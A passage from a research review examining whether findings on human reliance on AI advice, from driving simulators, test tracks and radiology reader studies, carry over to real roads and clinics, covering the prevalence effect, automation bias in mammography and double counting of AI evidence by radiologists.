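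But someone who is sure the car will stop doesn't think they are in danger, however serious a crash would be. We therefore expect this kind of crash on real roads too, though the 28% is not an estimate of how often it would happen there. That figure comes from one company's employees on an empty track, and even for similar drivers under the same conditions, the 95% interval is roughly 19% to 39%.

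*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports two experiments on a test track, one of them very similar to the earlier study. A third of the drivers crashed when an obstacle appeared without a warning from the system, whether or not they had to hold the wheel. Some of these drivers may also have been in the earlier study, so this shouldn't count as an independent replication.

In Pipkorn's other experiment, drivers didn't have to supervise the car, and it asked them to take over shortly before the obstacle became visible. All of them took over and avoided it. They also drove about as well as they did after a period of manual driving, whereas earlier simulator studies had found that people drove worse after automation. Pipkorn thinks this difference is more likely due to the timing of the request than to the use of a real car, because drivers were already back in control when the obstacle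 came into view.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulator results are most likely to hold on a road when they depend on what a driver can physically do or notice. In studies that directly compared drivers who were holding a device with drivers who weren't, Zhang and colleagues found that those holding one took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. On a real road, they would also have to put it down. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request, although only a handful of studies tested this. Someone who is reading can miss an icon on a real dashboard too. Fear might shrink both differences, for example by making drivers look up more often, but it is hard to see why it would reverse them.

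Findings that compare automated with manual driving are less certain. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers responded to hazards later when partial automation was steering than when they drove themselves. Pipkorn found no such disadvantage on the track when the car's request to take over came early enough. An engineer therefore shouldn't assume that the simulator result holds for a car that warns its driver at a different moment, or that Pipkorn's holds for a car that gives no warning.

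Takeover times in seconds don't carry over from simulators to real roads, and no simple correction would fix them. Eriksson's motorway drivers took over about a third faster than those in the simulator, but they knew that another request would come within a minute. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, people took over about one second faster the second time than the first. So an unexpected takeover on a real road could be slower than the simulator average, even if the driver is frightened.

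Averages also hide the cases that matter most for safety. If an obstacle is three seconds away, a driver who needs four seconds to take over will crash, and those four seconds won't be counted in the average. Zhang and colleagues note that the published averages leave out people who never responded, and that crashes may come from extremely slow responses that a meta-analysis of averages can't capture. A fast takeover can also be a poor one, because people in a hurry sometimes brake or steer too violently. Liang (2025) cites the meta-analysis as showing that drivers with more time take over better as well as later, but Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time.

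Drivers also partly choose how quickly they take over. Takeovers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their posture. Simulated urgency evidently affects people even when nobody can get hurt, but the urgent group includes studies that simply told participants to respond as fast as they could. Real danger would presumably affect how quickly drivers want to respond more than how quickly they can.

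How long people are willing to look away from the road is almost entirely a choice, so it is probably the measure that carries over worst. It depends on how frightened they are, what else they could be doing, and who is watching. The participants on the virtual ramp checked more when they were high up, although they knew they couldn't really fall. But a real car doesn't guarantee attention. In Victor's first experiment, some drivers looked away for more than eight seconds in a moving car with two researchers on board. They were on a closed track with no other traffic, where looking away was less dangerous than on a motorway. Neither a simulator nor a test track can therefore show how often drivers look away on their daily commute, so researchers have to observe them on the commute itself.

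## How often the AI is wrong and how rare the disease is

On a daily commute, driving automation may work for months without a serious failure. In the test-track experiments it failed after half an hour, and in the hotel-review task the AI was wrong on half the reviews. Experiments on medical AI also include many AI errors, and disease is usually far more common in them than in a clinic. More frequent errors or more common disease could change how people rely on AI, even if the stakes were the same.

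Researchers make rare events more common in experiments than in practice because waiting for them would take too long. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which ordinary reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.76 per 1,000 were found before the next screening, for a total of about seven. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) ran a commercial AI on older Swedish mammograms, and it missed 118 of 379 cancers (31%). At that rate, it would miss about two of the seven cancers per 1,000 women.

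To see 14 cancers that this AI has missed, a radiologist would have to read about 6,400 mammograms, which would take about 45 hours at 25 seconds each. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, included 14 such cancers in a set of 60 mammograms. Even a compromise between these two rates requires a lot of reading. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, put cancers in 10% of the images, and 20 untrained volunteers each had to look at 1,000 mammograms per condition, only 40 of which showed a cancer that the software had failed to mark correctly.

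The choice of cases also changes the AI's error rate. Half of the women in the set used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had cancer. On that set, the AI was wrong in 17.5% of cases, and nearly nine in ten of its errors were missed cancers. It raised false alarms for only 4% of the healthy women. But if seven in 1,000 women had cancer, the same AI would raise about 39 false alarms for every two cancers it missed. It would be wrong in about 4% of cases, and only one error in 20 would be a missed cancer. A radiologist who used this AI on both groups would get quite different impressions of how often it is wrong and whether its errors are mostly missed cancers or false alarms.

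### Learning from the AI's mistakes

People who often see an AI fail have a good reason to check it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly people respond to such failures. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

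Bids fell by only six cents between one failure and five, which is a rather weak response. For someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the value of using it would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill could explain why bids were low, but probably don't fully explain why they fell so little. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams also made no clear difference (p = 0.16), although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more.

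Other recent experiments suggest that people track an AI's reliability only loosely. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) varied an automated aid's reliability between blocks of trials and gave participants immediate feedback. They did worse when the aid got worse, but their trust in it didn't follow its reliability. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), drivers trusted the automation less after it failed, but their trust was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended. If the effect of a failure starts to fade that quickly, drivers may learn very little from failures that are months apart.

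These findings concern trust and willingness to use an AI. None of the three experiments measured whether people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. A direct test would give one group an AI that errs in half of all cases and another group an AI that errs in 2%, then compare how many of the same wrong answers each group rejected.

We would still expect people to miss a larger share of the AI's errors when those errors are rarer. Checking is worth less when the AI is usually right, as the model by Yin and colleagues implies, and people get less practice at it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that an aid with a reliability below about 70–75% can leave people worse off than no aid. An AI that is wrong in 30% to 50% of trials is around or below that level, so it is sensible for participants to be wary of it, while radiologists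 with a much better AI have less reason to be.

### The prevalence effect

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Kunar reports the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made this well known. Volunteers searched displays for a target, and the researchers varied its prevalence, the share of displays that contained it. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

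Some of these misses might be slips by people used to pressing "absent". But later experiments removed such slips, and people still missed more targets when targets were rare. Kunar describes two other causes. People give up the search sooner, and eye tracking confirms that they look at fewer places. They also want more evidence before they say a target is there, so they raise fewer false alarms.

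People can miss far more targets when the targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A particular sign of cancer can be about that rare in screening, even though cancer overall is more common.

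Radiologists show this effect too. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal work over nine months. They gave the patients invented names, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing a test case. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours.

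The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The clinic has its own routines and interruptions, and people may look harder in a test. Evans and colleagues could not avoid these differences. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy mammograms. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should care more about patients they believe to be real. This seems right, and it matters for any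 comparison of low-stakes with high-stakes work, because the radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers when they thought that patients depended on them.

It isn't clear how much of the effect is caution about reporting disease and how much is poorer reading. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and others in which prevalence did not change how well radiologists could separate diseased from healthy cases overall. If the same is true in the clinic, radiologists there mainly raise fewer false alarms and miss more disease. But the figures from Evans and colleagues suggest that radiologists may also separate the cases less well in the clinic. A standard measure of discrimination (d′, which is higher when people separate the two kinds of case better) comes to about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. We wouldn't put much weight on the difference, because there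 were only 50 cancers.

Higher stakes might offset part of the prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), rarity influenced people's searches more than reward did when the two conflicted. But people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same reward. Other remedies have mostly been disappointing. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls the effect stubborn and notes that it also occurs in airport screeners and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

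Rarity also appears to make wrong advice more harmful. In an experiment that Kunar cites, Drew and colleagues had people search for a letter T among Ls with software that marked likely locations. Wrong marks hurt their performance more when the T was rare. A study in which half of the patients have cancer may therefore overstate how well radiologists would catch an AI's misses in the clinic.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

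Much of the concern about AI in mammography comes from an experiment with a sham AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The sham AI suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. The radiologists' average experience with mammograms, also shown in the table, comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

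| Radiologists | Experience | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These gaps are very large, but they don't measure the harm done by wrong advice. The radiologists never read the mammograms without the AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 60% of the mammograms without the AI. Right advice would then have added about 20 points, and wrong advice would have taken away about 40. If they would have been right on only 40%, the benefit would be about 40 points and the harm about 20. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms would also contribute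 to the gap.

A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always mean a missed cancer either. Some neighbouring categories lead to the same treatment, so *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counted radiology residents as right if they chose any category in the correct group: benign, intermediate or malignant. Under that rule, some of the wrong answers in the 2023 experiment might count as right.

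Studies with an unaided comparison have found anything from no harm to a great deal:

- Taib and colleagues had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a real AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%.
- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.
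- In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists classified 24 cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only 7%.

The dermatologists answered before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. The British readers saw the AI's marks while they searched, and an unmarked area may have looked safe. They fixated on slightly fewer points per second when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44, compared with 0.47 unaided), but that difference is too small to explain much of the drop by itself.

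On healthy mammograms where the AI raised a false alarm, the British readers surprisingly did better with the AI than without it, correctly clearing 39% of the women compared with 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an example in which the AI's marks carried suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who marked a false finding fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. The AI may also have made readers less willing to recall anyone, which would lower false alarms but raise misses. Practice could have contributed too, since every reader used the AI in the second round.

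### A reading list that is half cancer

The reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues helps explain this pattern. They took mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women from a Swedish screening programme, along with the original radiologists' decisions. Three other radiologists then read the whole set, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. In each round, two of them assessed every mammogram separately and discussed any that either had flagged. Nobody told the three radiologists how many of the women had cancer.

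The table's first two columns of figures give the results after discussion. For the last two, we converted those results to 1,000 women, of whom seven have cancer.

| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Healthy women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 4.3 | 16 |
| Reader study without AI | 81% | 33% | 5.7 | 325 |
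| Reader study with AI | 75% | 14% | 5.2 | 139 |

The study radiologists found far more cancers than the original radiologists had, but they also recalled a third of the healthy women, which is too many for any screening programme. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realized that the set contained many cancers and became more willing to recall women. This is plausible, but the original radiologists were different people and could see each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prevalence.

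The AI's effect is clearer, because the same people read the same mammograms with and without it. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, where it should flag few women, and readers flagged fewer women when they used it. Individual readers changed from flagging a mammogram to clearing it 168 times, and about a third of those changes were mistakes. They changed from clearing to flagging only six times. After discussion, the readers using the AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, while 71 fewer healthy women were up for recall.

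This was partly overreliance, since readers gave up correct suspicions because the AI was wrong. But the test's mix of cases had also made them quick to suspect cancer, and the AI reduced that tendency. In real screening, moving toward the AI might have the opposite effect on misses. The radiologists who originally read each case had together flagged 64% of the cancers before discussion, while the AI alone flagged 69% with the same rate of false alarms. A radiologist who moved toward the AI there would find slightly more cancers. A reader study in which 50% of the cases are cancer can therefore be wrong even about whether an AI increases or reduces missed cancers.

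### From wrong advice to overall harm

A gap of 60 points between right and wrong advice sounds disastrous, but its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, then:

Overall accuracy = accuracy with right advice − e × gap

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases. Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so its errors lowered their overall accuracy by 0.30 × 60 = 18 points, to about 62%. If the AI were wrong in 3% of cases and the gap stayed the same, its errors would lower overall accuracy by 1.8 points, to about 78%.

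These losses are relative to an AI that never errs. Whether the radiologists would be better off without the AI depends on their unaided accuracy, which nobody measured. If it were 70%, the AI in the experiment, which errs in 30% of cases, would lower their accuracy by about eight points, while the one in the clinic, which errs in 3%, would raise it by about eight, even if they were equally inclined to follow both. An AI that erred in about 16% of cases would leave their accuracy unchanged.

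The gap would probably change, but it could widen or narrow. Radiologists who rarely notice the AI's mistakes may check it less, which would widen the gap. A better AI may make its mistakes mainly on cases that radiologists also get wrong alone, which would narrow the gap because their accuracy on those cases is already low. Low prevalence could also narrow it. In a clinic, radiologists would probably find fewer than 71% of the cancers in the British study even without AI, so the drop could be smaller than 32 points even though they missed more cancers.

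This uncertainty makes little difference to overall accuracy. Even if the inexperienced radiologists followed every wrong suggestion from an AI that errs in 3% of cases, their accuracy would fall by 2.4 percentage points rather than 1.8. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. When the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, simulated clinicians accepted its advice about eight percentage points more often, but their error rate fell from 21–41% to 5–9%. This result depends on how steeply reliance is assumed to rise with accuracy, though the rise would have to be far steeper for a better AI to cause more errors in total.

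Overall accuracy is a poor measure for screening, because someone who called every mammogram healthy would be right more than 99% of the time. If seven in every 1,000 women have cancer, the AI misses 31% of those cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the missed cancers drops by 32 percentage points, the AI's failure to mark cancers would cause about 0.7 additional misses per 1,000 women, or 700 in a programme that screens a million. This figure doesn't account for the cancers that radiologists found only because the AI marked them. It is also rough, since it combines a miss rate from one study with a drop from another. The effect is still not negligible, though it is much smaller than the 32% that a headline might suggest.

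An average error rate can also hide bad periods. An AI that errs in 1% of cases for 11 months and in 25% for one month after a faulty update has an average error rate of 3%. With a constant 60-point gap, the loss from its errors would be 0.6 points in a normal month and 15 in the bad one. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good AI might overlook such a change. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases.

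## Radiologists in reading tests and in the clinic

Most experiments on wrong AI advice in mammography recruited professional radiologists, so one of the main objections to online studies doesn't apply to them. Radiologists have long practice with mammograms and know what a missed cancer can do to a patient. But they took part in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a prepared set of images whose diagnoses the researchers already know. Missing a tumour in a reader study harms nobody, because the patients' treatment doesn't depend on the answers.

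One way to find out how much this matters is to give radiologists mammograms they once read for real patients and see whether they reach the same decisions.

### The same mammograms, with and without a patient

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared how nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. Each reread mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had read in the clinic, and the researchers compared the new recommendations with the original ones. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another in the clinic (p < 0.01). Taken at face value, these results mean that reader studies make radiologists look less accurate and less consistent than they are with patients.

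Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about tests. They recruited ten screening readers in Australia, with a median of 19 years' experience, and assembled a test of 200 examinations for each reader from that reader's past reports. Five readers took the test twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workstation and once in a laboratory. The other five took it only in the laboratory, without the women's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use for comparison.

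Soh and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, to measure how well the test decisions matched the original ones. W is calculated by ranking the breasts from least to most suspicious in each of the two readings, then adding each breast's two ranks. If three breasts come in the same order both times, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, which is as far apart as they can be, and W is 1. If the order is reversed, all three sums are 4 and W is 0. If only the two most suspicious breasts swap places, the sums are 2, 5 and 5, and W is 0.75.

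The first three rows of the table compare a test with the original clinical decisions. The last row comes from five other readers who took the same laboratory test twice, and it shows how consistent readers are when nothing changes. We added the last column, which converts W into an approximate rank correlation.

| Comparison | Earlier mammograms | W | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and test at own workstation | yes | 0.72 | 0.44 |
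| Clinic and laboratory test | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinic and laboratory test | no | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Laboratory test taken twice | yes | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The conversion matters because two unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.5 rather than 0. Soh and colleagues call W values from 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable", but a correlation of 0.44 is not especially high. The comparison with the last row is more encouraging. Even when readers repeated an identical test, they disagreed with their own earlier decisions quite often, so only a small part of the mismatch between test and clinic seems to come from the test itself. Agreement was lowest without earlier mammograms, but different readers took that version, so the missing images may not be the whole reason.

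The readers also distinguished cancers from healthy breasts somewhat better in the tests than in the clinic. The difference was significant in only four of 15 comparisons, and neither sensitivity nor specificity differed significantly. Soh and colleagues still suspect that readers found more cancers when tested.

The selection of cases may explain this more simply. A full set contained ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, so the reader's clinical sensitivity on the set was 50% by design. If the reader had a 70% chance of finding each of these cancers on any reading, they would find about 14 of the 20 in the test, and their sensitivity would appear to rise by 20 points without any change in skill or effort. Five of the ten sets had fewer missed cancers, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

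Differences in the information available to radiologists may explain why the two studies' results differ. According to Soh and colleagues, the radiologists in the earlier study had computer-aided diagnosis software in the clinic but not in the laboratory, so the software could have contributed to their better performance in the clinic. It might also have made their readings more alike by drawing their attention to the same places. Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same in both settings, except where they removed the earlier mammograms.

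Neither Gur's nor Soh's study isolates the effect of having a real patient, and both used tests with far more cancers than ordinary screening. Soh and colleagues mention another earlier study in which readers found more cancers in the clinic than in a test, but those readers had ultrasound and magnified images only in the clinic. The radiologists Evans and colleagues tested missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. If concern for patients made radiologists much better at finding cancer, we would expect them to miss fewer in the clinic, even without extra images. So the absence of a patient doesn't seem to be the main weakness of reader studies when radiologists read without AI. Gur's and Soh's studies didn't vary AI advice, so they can't show whether radiologists respond to it the same way in a test as in the clinic.

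### An AI more accurate than most of its users

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied AI advice directly, with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

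The AI gave a probability that each possible finding was present. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the space between the lungs. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as closeness to the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which could itself be wrong.

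The setting was unusually close to the participants' normal work. Most worked for companies that provide remote reading to hospitals, and the interface resembled the one they usually used. About 60% had worked with AI tools before. They knew the X-rays came from past patients, but they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants had similar skill and made a similar effort. None of the patients had earlier X-rays, so the original radiologists didn't have the advantage of older images.

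The researchers also randomly offered some participants a bonus for accuracy. The closer their probabilities were to the expert opinion, the better their chance of winning $120. The bonus made no significant difference to the results. The 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group, who weren't paid, performed about as well as the others.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked, but they didn't combine it well with the AI's predictions.

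The average effect combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. A radiologist who correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's prediction would do at least as well with the AI as without it, on average, at every level of the AI's confidence. The radiologists' mistake must therefore have been more specific than paying too little attention to the AI.

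### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with a formula for updating odds. Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The formula is:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a given prediction occurs in patients with the finding than in patients without it. Someone who updates correctly gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own (d = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The values that best fit the radiologists' behaviour were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. The best fit also had them treating the AI's evidence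 as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 16 of these 20, and also of 16 of the 80 patients without pneumonia. Half of the 32 patients with the shadow have pneumonia, so a radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability of pneumonia at 50%. If the AI responds only to the same shadow and also gives a probability of 50%, the radiologist should stay at 50%, because the AI has added no new information.

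A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will instead count the same shadow twice. The shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, so the AI's prediction seems to multiply the odds of pneumonia by four. The radiologist's estimate of the odds rises from 1 to 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

Giving the AI too little weight reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With b = 0.26, the odds rise to 4^0.26, or about 1.43, and the probability to 59%. If the AI had also detected a reassuring detail and given a probability of 40%, the radiologist should have moved down to 40%. But 40% is still twice the base rate of 20%, so it looks like evidence for pneumonia, and the same calculation raises the radiologist's probability to about 56%. The real radiologists also raised their probabilities, on average, when the AI gave one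 between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by the predicted effect of double counting. In about a quarter of them, radiologists were expected to do better with the AI despite double counting, and the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In another 22.5%, double counting was expected to move radiologists in the wrong direction, and the error grew by 4.2 points. In the remaining half, radiologists were expected to move in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error grew by 3.2 points. Across all the assessments, these effects almost cancel out.

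The weights are less certain than the main finding, that a more accurate AI didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. They come from only 68 of the 227 radiologists, because the calculation requires the same person to read the same patient with and without the AI. Almost half of those 68 worked for the Vietnamese hospital group. The weights also depend on a statistical model of what each radiologist had noticed, while the main finding does not.

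We expect double counting to persist in hospitals because it doesn't come from a lack of motivation. The $120 bonus made no clear difference, and in the Nairobi experiment, offering students a month's income didn't help them work out what a positive mammogram meant. A radiologist who worries about a patient still can't easily tell how much of the AI's prediction comes from the shadow they have already seen.

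The low weight radiologists gave the AI's output seems more likely to change. In the experiment they had seen 50 examples of that output and some figures on the AI's performance, whereas radiologists in a hospital may use the same system for years. This difference matters for Agarwal and colleagues' recommendation to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If experience with a particular AI taught radiologists when its output added information they lacked, combining the two would look better than it did in the experiment.

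This result is consistent with the experiments in which radiologists followed a great deal of wrong advice, because people can underweight an AI on average and still follow it in some of the cases where it is wrong. The advice in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues was also more definite. The sham AI named a single category, and it had been right on the first ten cases. A reported probability of 45% is not wrong in the way a category can be, so radiologists cannot simply accept or reject it.

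### What experience protects against

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* suggests that experience helps radiologists dismiss false alarms. Its nine readers were three residents with at most a year of experience in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. They read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI, which had raised a false alarm on half of them. The false alarms swayed the residents but not the neuroradiologists, and the table shows the effect on their recommendations. Each group made 30 assessments of false alarms.

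| Readers | Follow-up MRIs for false alarms, without AI | With AI | Aneurysms found, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 9 | 21 | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 7 | 9 | 97% | 97% |
| Very experienced | 8 | 6 | 94% | 97% |

The AI therefore had clear harms and clear benefits only for the residents. They missed almost a third of the aneurysms without it and none with it. The other readers had little room to improve. All three groups read faster with the AI, by 43 seconds per scan on average.

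Each group had three people, so one unusually cautious or trusting resident could have changed these figures a lot. The groups differed in specialty as well as experience. The study also made reliance easy. To build trust in the AI, the researchers showed readers five examples in which it was right, and they told readers to look at its marks before the original images.

Other studies give less reason to trust experience as a safeguard. The very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were still far less accurate when the sham AI was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their own data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from AI. Another analysis they cite found that how well radiologists knew their own accuracy was a better predictor. This makes sense, because a radiologist choosing between their own view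 and the AI's needs a fair estimate of how accurate each is.

The type of AI error may explain part of the difference. A neuroradiologist can recognize a harmless loop in a blood vessel when the AI marks it, but when the AI misses something, even an expert has no mark to check. The British screening readers were also very experienced, yet with the AI they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. The aneurysm study didn't test missed aneurysms, but many of its readers trusted that the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might overlook. We think experience probably protects radiologists more against the AI's false alarms than against its misses, although no study here compares the two in the same readers.

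In a hospital, even an expert who recognizes a false alarm may act on it. Two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. In the test, the neuroradiologists could dismiss the marks without justifying it to anyone. Their results may therefore be a good guide to what such experts would believe in practice, but a worse one to how many follow-up scans they would order.

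Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability might make radiologists raise their estimates of the probability of a finding in response to an AI but never lower them. They rejected this because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But the X-rays were historical and nobody could sue over them, so the result doesn't rule out that radiologists would be more reluctant to lower their estimates for a living patient.

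### Three departments in one hospital

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of radiologists at work in a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools, one to look for lung cancer on CT scans, another to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. In all three, radiologists formed their own judgment before looking at the AI's result, which usually differed from theirs. None of the tools explained its results.

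The lung radiologists took these disagreements seriously. They zoomed in on each spot the AI had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older scans before accepting or rejecting the mark. When the AI marked three spots that one radiologist hadn't, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another held back a report when the AI was temporarily unavailable, and tried to get its result before finishing the case without it.

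The breast radiologists mostly ignored their AI, glancing at its marks and dismissing them as harmless tissue they had already considered. Each saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. The children's radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool, but they rarely changed their minds either. The tool gave bone ages in years and months, while they worked in whole years, and they couldn't work out how it had arrived at such precise figures.

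The effort and value of checking explain why one department used its AI and another didn't better than the stakes do, since a missed breast cancer can be as deadly as a missed lung cancer. A CT scan lets a radiologist examine a suspicious spot from several angles and settle the question. The children's radiologists could only look again at the same X-ray and the same reference book. The breast radiologists had little time, and years of disagreements had persuaded them that checking was seldom worthwhile. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest similar reasons but can't separate their effects, because they studied only three departments, each with a different tool.

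This fits the results of the maze and puzzle experiments better than it fits a simple rule that people check more when more is at stake. Participants in those experiments caught more of the AI's errors when they could easily verify an answer, and the lung radiologists had the hospital's best means of verification. High stakes may have made them willing to spend the extra time, but didn't have that effect in the breast department.

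Observation can't show whether ignoring the AI was a mistake. In one case, a breast radiologist called a woman back for more images because of an area that the AI hadn't marked. A colleague who examined the new images judged the area harmless, so following the AI might have spared the woman a second visit. But Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term results for the patients, and they don't count how often each department changed its diagnoses. They describe unengaged radiologists as either ignoring the AI or accepting its answers without reflection, but in almost all the cases they recount from the breast and children's departments, the radiologists ignored it.

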